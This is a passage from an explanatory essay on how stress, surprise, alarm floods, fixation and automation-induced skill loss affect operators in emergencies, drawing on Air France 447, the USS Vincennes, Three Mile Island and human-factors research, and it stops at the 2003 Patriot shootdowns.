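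Startle explains much less well why the pilot kept the nose up. BEA treats this as a separate problem and does not settle on an answer. It examined the position of his seat and found no sign that an awkward posture had made him pull back by accident. He may have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the trouble began, which would be persistence with a first plan. Or the roll may have taken up his attention, as Easterbrook's theory would predict. But an ordinary high workload could have done the same, because in alternate law the aircraft responded to sideways stick movements in a way he wasn't used to.

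It is also unclear whether the crew heard the stall warning. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned height, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. At one point a pilot pressed the lit button that cancels cautions rather than the unlit button beside it, which would have silenced the alarm. BEA cites experiments in which people given conflicting sights and sounds tended to rely on what they saw, and the cockpit display had no clear visual sign of a stall.

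On the other hand, the pilot flying set full thrust when the continuous warning began. Pilots at the time learned to do this for an approaching stall at low altitude, so he may have heard the warning and responded with the wrong version of the drill. He may also have stopped believing the warning when full thrust didn't work. BEA compared seventeen similar flights that landed safely. Many of those crews noticed their stall warnings but considered them inconsistent with the situation. Disbelieving the warning was therefore common, so these pilots' particular failings can't fully explain it.

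### USS Vincennes

The crew of Flight 447 couldn't explain what they were seeing, whereas the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, had the wrong explanation for what they saw on 3 July 1988.

The ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. One of the ship's guns had stopped working, and an Iranian patrol plane had turned towards it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the ship destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting it. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* reports that two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people aboard.

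The ship's recordings differ from what the crew reported. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes tapes that show the airliner steadily climbing, gaining speed and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members in the control room reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* says they also concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. Another American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

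Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". On this view, the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the information fit. The aircraft already looked like an attacker because it came from Bandar Abbas, was flying towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

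Fogarty's finding is plausible, but he was judging the crew's state of mind afterwards. Some of the errors have simpler explanations. An operator may have left his equipment pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away, and so picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground. The displays gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare it with earlier values from memory. A calm person could make either error, though stress would make both more likely. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also doubted that the errors, even taken together, had made a decisive difference.

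In 1990 the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Gary Klein and colleagues found that naval officers seldom compared courses of action. They mostly recognised a situation as a familiar type, or built a story that explained the evidence, and then took the action that seemed to fit. Most of the difficulty was in identifying approaching aircraft. A wrong story is so harmful partly because officers may decide to fire based on it with little further thought.

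In the same programme, James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston found that stress made team members think less about the team and more about their own tasks, and that teams performed worse as a result. This resembles attentional narrowing, with people paying less attention to their colleagues. Teams in simulated air defence did better after they had practised passing on information without being asked, and after they had learned to review their own mistakes. These exercises involved time pressure and ambiguous information, but no danger to the participants.

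### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Simulator experiments can show how surprise affects pilots by giving them expected and unexpected versions of the same emergency, whereas an accident report can't show how the same crew would have coped without the surprise.

In an experiment published in 2013 by Stephen Casner and two colleagues, eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator and dealt with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded much as they had learned to when the emergencies were presented as in training, but when the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were often less suitable and varied widely from pilot to pilot. Pilots who know that a stall is coming next don't have to recognise it, and Casner's group suspected that pilots were memorising the training exercise and so learning less about the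 emergency itself.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots each recover from one stall they anticipated and one that surprised them. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when surprised. Because the same pilots flew both versions, a difference in skill between two groups can't explain the result.

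These experiments are good evidence that surprise impairs a practised response. They don't show how often pilots would fail in a real emergency, because the samples are small and the researchers deliberately chose difficult situations. They also don't separate startle from surprise very well. A pilot who responds late might have frozen for a moment or needed time to work out what was happening.

The crew of Flight 447 experienced something like both versions. Within the previous six months, both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator. In the exercise, the problem arose soon after take-off, the crew was briefed on it beforehand, and some pilots said it produced no failure messages. Over the Atlantic, the problem arose during cruise and produced a succession of messages. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure they had practised. This comparison is weaker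 evidence than an experiment because almost everything else was different too.

True surprise is hard to arrange in a simulator study because the pilots know that something is likely to happen, although Montague reports that training with unpredictable scenarios helped pilots in a later experiment at Delft. Landman (2023) tested 40 airline pilots on an expected stall before a training session and on a surprising one after it. She calls the second test only "quasi-transfer" because it took place in the same simulator. Ordinary simulators may also behave unrealistically in a deep stall, where there is little flight data to base them on. Landman, Groen and colleagues used one with a special model of how an aircraft behaves after it stalls.

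The main limitation of simulator studies is that pilots know they are not in danger, though they may worry about looking incompetent. Real fear probably makes narrowing and persistence worse, so simulator results may understate the problem. Fear might also make some people concentrate harder, but researchers can't ethically frighten pilots enough to find out.

In a study for the US Army published in 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues took recruits up in an aircraft, staged an engine failure and told them that the pilot would have to ditch in the sea. The recruits then had to fill in forms about their belongings and answer questions on emergency instructions. They made more mistakes than soldiers who had not been through the staged emergency. But the recruits were passengers, with no control over the aircraft and no practised skill to fall back on.

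## Working out what has happened

A waterworks operator who stays calm through the first minute still has to explain the low chlorine reading. If the pump has failed, a sample of the water will also be low in chlorine. If slime has coated the sensor, the pump will be running at full speed and the sample will contain too much chlorine. Diagnosis consists largely of using a mental model to predict the signs of each possible fault, then looking for the fault whose predicted signs match the real ones.

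A sign helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule puts this as a formula:

odds of A over B after the sign = odds before the sign × P(sign if A) / P(sign if B)

A low reading is about equally likely whether the pump has failed or the sensor is coated, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A sample full of chlorine is very unlikely if the pump has failed, so finding one almost rules out pump failure. Operators don't calculate such ratios, but the rule helps show how a diagnosis goes wrong. They may misjudge a ratio because a sign doesn't mean what they think, or they may face more signs than they can compare. They may also fixate on one explanation and stop asking how well the signs fit any other. The crew at Three Mile Island had all three problems.

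### The reactor and its pressurizer

The second reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a closed loop. Pumps drove the water through the uranium core and then through two steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The loop normally ran at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), which kept the water liquid far above its usual boiling point. The water had to keep cooling the core even after a shutdown, because the core's radioactive material kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the amount produced at full power.

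A tall tank called the pressurizer, connected to the loop, held water with steam above it. The steam acted as a cushion, shrinking when the water in the loop expanded. Normally there was no steam elsewhere in the loop, so operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole loop contained. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer released steam if the pressure rose too high, and operators could close a separate block valve if the relief valve stuck open.

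If water filled the pressurizer completely, the cushion would disappear. Operators called this "going solid". Because water hardly compresses, pressure in a solid system is difficult to control, and a surge can damage equipment. The crew's training and the plant's technical rules both stressed not letting the pressurizer fill.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

At about 4:00 a.m., the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped and the turbine shut down. The water in the reactor loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened, as designed, and the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. Water and steam escaped through it for about two hours and twenty minutes.

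When the light for the relief valve went out in the control room, the crew took this as near proof that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical command to open. It would have gone out whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it gave no evidence of which had happened. The plant had added the light only after the same valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

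The pressure kept falling. After two minutes, two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The water level in the pressurizer had briefly dropped, but by three and a half minutes it had passed its normal upper limit of 260 inches, on a scale where 400 meant full. About a minute later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began draining water from the loop.

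This was sensible given the crew's mental model. They took the rising level to mean that the loop was filling up, and the pumps were filling it faster. Frederick later testified that he had thought the injection was excessive and the system would soon be solid. The crew also had a harmless explanation for the pumps starting, because the pressure had sometimes dropped far enough to start them after earlier turbine shutdowns.

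At first the level rose partly because the pumps were adding water faster than it escaped, and partly because the water was expanding as it warmed. But about five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure fell so low that water in the reactor began to boil. Steam displaced the water around the core, pushing it up into the pressurizer. From then on the level stayed high while the loop emptied, and the crew's rule for judging how much water they had no longer worked.

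In the first 100 minutes the loop lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the valve and the crew's draining. The emergency pumps at full flow could have supplied three times the average loss of about 320 gallons a minute, but they were running at less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but said that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to that action.

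Meanwhile, a second fault distracted the crew. Backup pumps were running to supply the steam generators, but two closed valves blocked the water. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights showing that the valves were closed, and the crew overlooked the other for eight minutes. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but trouble with the steam generators and the equipment that supplied them occupied the shift supervisor and one operator for most of the first hour.

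Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the main pumps, which circulated water through the core, began to shake because they were now pumping steam as well. The crew feared that the shaking would break them and turned off all four by 5:41, as their instructions required. This ended the forced flow that had been carrying heat away, and the top of the core became uncovered. At 6:22 the block valve was finally closed. The crew took almost another hour to restore strong injection, which suggests that they still didn't understand how much water was missing. Inspections years later found that about half the core had melted.

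### What the control room showed

In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined the control room. They built a full-size mock-up of it from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what they had done in the first 150 minutes of the accident.

The most useful evidence of an open relief valve was the pressure and temperature in the tank that caught its discharge. The gauges for these were on a panel outside the main operating area and showed only current values, with no chart of how they had changed. No instrument measured flow through the valve. The crew could read the temperature of its discharge pipe, but they had no information on how fast the pipe should cool after the valve closed.

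The room had 750 alarm lights, arranged without regard to priority or function. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The President's Commission found that the printer listing the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some readings also went off scale because designers had not chosen the instruments' ranges with an accident in mind.

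Malone and colleagues also checked the panels against standards for good design. On three important sub-panels, the displays failed 91 per cent of the applicable criteria. This figure does not measure how those failures affected the accident. The status light is a clearer case, because a military design standard of the time already warned against the same arrangement. Under that standard, a light going out should not signal that an action is complete, and a change in a display should reflect a change in the equipment, not merely a command to it.

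### Davis-Besse, 1977

A better control room might not have been enough, judging by an incident eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there too, the pressure fell, and the water level in the pressurizer rose. According to the President's Commission, the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the rising level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and there were no serious consequences.

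Crews in two different control rooms had therefore made the same mistake. This suggests that the cause was a mental model the operators shared, in which a high level in the pressurizer meant plenty of water throughout the system. Two accidents aren't many to generalise from, but the Three Mile Island crew's abilities don't explain them well. The shift supervisor on duty there had scored higher than any other operator at the plant in that year's requalification examination.

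More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. A colleague asked the company to give operators clearer instructions. In 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators of other plants. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company's training didn't draw attention to this. A crew that knew the record would have considered a stuck valve more likely from the start.

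### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of more alarms than an operator can read and act on. Floods arise partly because designers usually give each measurement its own alarm. When one fault upsets a plant, many measurements go out of range almost at once, and the alarms for the consequences make the alarm for the cause hard to find. The same thing can happen in a cockpit. A single faulty sensor set off several alerts on each of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

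Oil refineries and chemical plants are also prone to alarm floods. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next five hours, the operators tried to bring its units back to normal while liquid hydrocarbons collected in a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed this valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The liquid overflowed into the system for burning off waste gas and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

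HSE also criticised the screens for giving no overview of the process, which might have helped an operator notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving. Instead the operators faced what HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls a barrage of alarms. The regulator's full investigation report counted 275 in the last 11 minutes. Even with the alarms split equally between them, the two operators had less than five seconds for each. If it took 15 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do (an invented but generous figure), each operator could have dealt with 44 and left more than 90 unread.

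Industry has since agreed on rough limits. The main guides are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), written for the process industries, collects their figures. The limits in the table apply to one operator or console. The figures for Longford, an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998, come from the briefing note *Alarm handling* and are converted here to ten-minute rates.

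| Measure | Recommended limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | Longford: 2 to 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 (ISA-18.2) or 20 (EEMUA 191) | Longford, during one incident: about 120; Milford Haven: about 250 between two operators |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Less than 1 per cent | |
| Share of alarms given high priority | About 5 per cent | Milford Haven: 87 per cent |

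The alarm limit for steady running is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. The IChemE Safety Centre counts an alarm flood as starting when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when it drops below five. These are working conventions, and the Centre advises other industries and smaller plants to adjust them.

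There is little experimental evidence for particular numbers. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, had 45 volunteers pick out target messages from a scrolling list while also comparing rotated shapes. They varied the interval between messages (one, four or eight seconds) and the share of messages that were targets (2, 6 or 10 per cent). People did worse when messages came every second, but equally well at four and eight seconds, and the share of targets made no significant difference. With only five people for each combination of interval and share, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Even a message every eight seconds is 75 in ten minutes, far above the recommended limits. The volunteers managed that rate because they only had to recognise a message, whereas a plant operator has to work out why the alarm sounded and what to do about it.

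Trials of systems that hide the less important alarms have had disappointing results. Stanton and colleagues describe a 1989 trial by Sanquist and Fujita in which a new display removed 80 per cent of the alarms and colour-coded the rest. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Another trial found no improvement from suppressing alarms. One explanation is that an alarm that calls for no action can still help with diagnosis, for example by showing which part of the plant failed first. If the computer hides it, the operator has to look for the same information elsewhere.

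It seems safer to remove alarms that are useless at any time. *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26 per cent. This shows that a plant can become quieter in normal running, but not whether its operators would diagnose a major upset any faster.

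### Holding on to the first explanation

Fixation is keeping to an explanation, or continuing to rule one out, when the evidence no longer supports it. It resembles the way people in Luchins's water jug experiments persisted with their first plan, but it also affects how people interpret new evidence.

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's discharge pipe reached 285°F. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the valve or one near it had been leaking for weeks, so the crew were used to readings of almost 200°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, thought the reading came from heat left over from when the valve had opened briefly at the start of the accident. Water then collected in the basement of the reactor building, the temperature and pressure in the building rose, and instruments detected more neutrons than they should have. The crew found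 some other explanation for each sign or didn't see its significance.

People can make serious mistakes by explaining away signs one at a time. Suppose that five signs are each three times as likely if a valve is open as if it is closed. No single sign is strong evidence, but together they multiply the odds of an open valve by 3⁵, or 243. That figure would be too high for Three Mile Island, because Bayes' rule allows such multiplication only for independent signs, and several of the signs there came from the same escaping water. Even so, the signs together gave the crew much stronger evidence of an open valve than any one of them did alone.

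The operators also saw evidence that seemed to confirm a wrong explanation. The water level in one steam generator kept rising after they had shut its control valves, so they suspected that the generator was leaking and that the leak had caused the water in the basement. About 87 minutes into the accident they isolated the generator, and the pressure in the reactor building fell slightly. Malone and colleagues note that this tended to support the theory, although the open relief valve was the cause of both the water and the pressure.

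Malone and colleagues found that the crew developed several false theories, all based on the assumption that the relief valve had closed. In 1990 the psychologists Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described this pattern as a distinct kind of fixation, in which people keep changing their explanation but never consider the right one. It is harder for colleagues to spot than plain stubbornness, because the people involved seem to be keeping an open mind.

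Someone who arrives later may not share the assumption. In a 1984 study of nuclear crews in simulators, Woods found that crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their errors in diagnosis, which were discovered only when an outsider stepped in. Malone's team likewise credits people new to the problem with working out that the relief valve was open. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. At about 6:00 a.m. the manufacturer's representative asked by telephone whether the block valve was shut. Frederick testified on one occasion that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and on another that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. George Kunder, a technical superintendent, had arrived at 4:45 and seen at once that high level and low pressure should not occur together, but the valve stayed open for another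 hour and a half.

### Procedures based on symptoms

Before 1979, emergency procedures at American nuclear plants were mostly event-based. The crew identified the event, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, and then followed the instructions for it. This works for events the procedure writers foresaw, but they can't write a procedure for every combination of failures. If 100 components can each fail in one way, there are 4,950 pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. At Three Mile Island the crew faced a stuck valve, a misleading light and blocked backup water, along with unrelated trouble in the equipment that supplied the steam generators.

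Even a single failure could produce symptoms that did not match the procedure for it. Under the plant's procedure for a loss of coolant, the crew had to look for low pressure and a low level in the pressurizer. A leak from most parts of the loop produces those symptoms, but a leak at the top of the pressurizer produces low pressure and a high level. The procedure also set a minimum pressure for running the main pumps. After about 15 minutes the crew were running them below that pressure, unaware that the procedure applied. As Malone and colleagues point out, it was relevant from the thirteenth second, but the crew had no reason to use it until they recognised the leak more than two hours later. The symptoms it listed gave them little help in recognising the leak.

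After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. Whatever has gone wrong, the crew now begins by checking whether the plant is still performing a few vital functions. Procedures for Westinghouse reactors, for example, include repeated checks of six functions, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping enough water in the loop. Each check uses specific instrument readings and leads to specific actions.

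One important reading is the subcooling margin, which shows how far the water in the loop is from boiling:

subcooling margin = boiling temperature at the current pressure − actual temperature

At the loop's normal pressure, water boils at about 647°F, which leaves a margin of roughly 40 degrees above the hottest water leaving the core. Between 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the pressure was about 1,015 psi and the average temperature was 550°F. Water at that pressure boils at about 548°F, according to standard steam tables, so no margin remained. A symptom-based procedure calls for running the emergency pumps at full flow when the margin is lost, even if the level in the pressurizer is high. A crew following such a procedure would have restored the flow within a minute or two of cutting it, even without knowing that a valve had stuck.

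The people who wrote the new procedures already knew how this accident had gone. The approach also needs an action that is safe under every likely explanation. The waterworks operator has one, since closing the outlet protects the town whether the fault is in the pump or the sensor. The approach needs trustworthy readings too, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also required plants to display the subcooling margin and the relief valve's actual position.

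Crews still have to diagnose the fault eventually, because they can't stop a leak without finding it. In 1994 Emilie Roth and colleagues published a study of licensed crews using the new procedures in difficult simulated emergencies. The crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong in order to notice when the instructions didn't quite fit the situation and decide what to do about it.

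## Skills that fade when the machine does the work

A waterworks operator who has correctly traced the problem to the sensor still has to act. That requires skills the operator used every week before the controller took over the dosing but has not practiced for a year.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial processes, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for the operator.

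Bainbridge began with manual skill. An experienced operator raises a flow to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects too far the other way and keeps the flow swinging around the target. She cited studies of process operators for this difference, then said that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An expert who has only been watching may therefore have become a novice again. When the flow swings, such an operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Bainbridge cited no study for this deterioration, and later experiments only partly support it.

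Bainbridge's next concern was operators' knowledge of the process, which they need to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. As evidence, she asked readers to consider a school subject they had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. She also argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she reported a worry that such plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

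Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge held that operators keep in mind predictions and decisions based on the readings, such as when a tank will be full and what to do before then, rather than the raw readings themselves. This picture takes time to build. She wrote that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in the middle of a fault doesn't have that time. She gave no source for the early arrivals, so they illustrate her argument but don't measure how long operators need.

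Finally, she considered the job of checking the computer. Engineers automate a decision because a computer can make it faster than a person, using more information, but they then ask a person to check it. The person can't repeat the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the engineers automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer that judgement when the person and the computer disagree. This argument is logical and doesn't depend on data, but it has limits. People can often recognise a bad result that they couldn't have improved on, as when a passenger who can't drive sees that the car is heading for a wall.

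Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, but running the process manually would also have kept them in practice. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

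### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are good subjects for studying skill loss because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a simulator. Each flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and also by hand using only the basic instruments.

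The pilots also had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally follows the route and moves on to each new leg by itself. In another test, the experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the altimeter, heading indicator and airspeed readings go wrong one after another. A second airline pilot sat alongside and did routine tasks on request, but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

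Eleven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay in practice. Two sometimes turned off the flight director as well, and none practised navigating by beacons alone.

| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, by hand from basic instruments | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Holding speed during arrival, by hand from basic instruments | 7 of 48 attempts (4 of 48 with the autopilot) |
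| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Avoiding a stall warning with all airspeed readings wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, remembering what came next and working out which instrument to trust. Only one completed the navigation exercise without making any of the listed errors. Nearly all said aloud that an instrument looked wrong, but many didn't follow up. Five didn't visibly check the other altimeters when theirs was faulty, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, fourteen pilots correctly lowered the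 nose at the first stall warning. Half of the group had the problem under control after at most two warnings, but the others had between four and thirteen.

This agrees with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures had not. So Bainbridge appears to have been more right about knowledge than about manual skill, at least for people who had learned the manual skill thoroughly. Manual skill does fade somewhat. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. The paper also notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged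 airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on only one occasion and had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that the pilots' skills had declined. Perhaps most pilots have always been poor at diagnosing faulty instruments. The best evidence that automation played a part comes from asking the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts more often wandered from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they mentally follow what the computer is doing, and lose them otherwise.

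That may be right, but tiredness or lower ability might cause both the daydreaming and the mistakes. With only sixteen pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

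### Out of the loop

A well-practiced pilot can still take over badly if they don't know what the aircraft has been doing. Operators who have only been watching a system are "out of the loop", meaning that they lack both current knowledge of the system and practice in controlling it. Laboratory experiments can partly separate these two problems, because people don't forget a skill in the hour or so that an experiment lasts. If people recover worse after an hour of automation, it is probably because they have lost track of the situation.

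In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when automation fails, using a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) helped people choose routes. They compared five levels of automation. At the lowest level, people chose for themselves. At the intermediate levels, the program recommended routes, or chose one subject to the person's approval or veto. At the highest level, it decided everything. When the program failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to make their next decisions and understood the situation less well than people who had been choosing for themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well, but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

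Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. On this view, understanding comes from having to make decisions, so the waterworks operator could read every number on the screen all night and still not understand the trend.

In a later study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people do a more demanding control task while a computer took over different parts of it. During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but that arrangement made recovery worse when the computer failed. People had better situation awareness when the computer chose what to do, so awareness doesn't always fall as the computer does more.

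### Does more automation make recovery worse?

These experiments suggest that more automation improves routine work but makes recovery harder when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for it in a meta-analysis of eighteen experiments.

They first ranked the systems in each experiment by how much the automation did. In medicine, for example, a computer might draw attention to symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment itself. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. They then measured how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, using Kendall's τ:

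τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

With three systems there are three pairs. If performance is better with the more automated system in two pairs and worse in the other, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. (Ties need a small adjustment.)

Averaged across studies, τ was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for workload. These averages support the trade-off, but recovery got worse with more automation in only five of the nine studies that measured it. The method also ignores the size of effects. It counts a difference only if it was statistically significant and otherwise treats the systems as tied.

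Onnasch and colleagues concluded that recovery suffers most once the computer starts choosing actions as well as analysing information. The average τ for recovery was −0.90 in studies that crossed this boundary. The boundary would be useful to designers if it were well established, but only two of the six studies in that group measured recovery, and Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both.

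In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the eighteen studies used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found no effect either.

They also doubted that real automation can be placed on a single scale. Several airlines gave up rules based on fixed levels because pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in different ways. Casner's pilots, for example, held their assigned speed less reliably with partial automation than with none after abandoning an approach. They strayed from it in 12 of 32 cases when flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, but in only 2 of 32 with neither.

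Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning came to this view through years of experiments with control-room crews. They titled a 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. They then published their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), in which licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator worked through test procedures for a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of computer assistance. Situation awareness rose with automation, and they found no sign that more automation made crews worse at dealing with a failure.

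Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve failed to close, but the computer assistance kept working, so crews never had to manage without it. Working assistance should make a broken valve easier to deal with. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what those readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on failures. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation.

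Three of the four people who wrote this reply had also written the meta-analysis, but their point about the valve is good, and the experiment is weak evidence against the trade-off. That doesn't show that the trade-off applies to professionals, because the meta-analysis contained almost no evidence about them. Wickens and colleagues themselves call this an open question. Professionals might recover better than students because they know more about the system, or worse because they have relied on the automation for years. Neither side's experiments lasted long enough to show how years of reliance affect skill, which was Bainbridge's main worry.

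### The Patriot shootdowns

Operators can also lack a skill because nobody taught it to them. The US Army's ground-based Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

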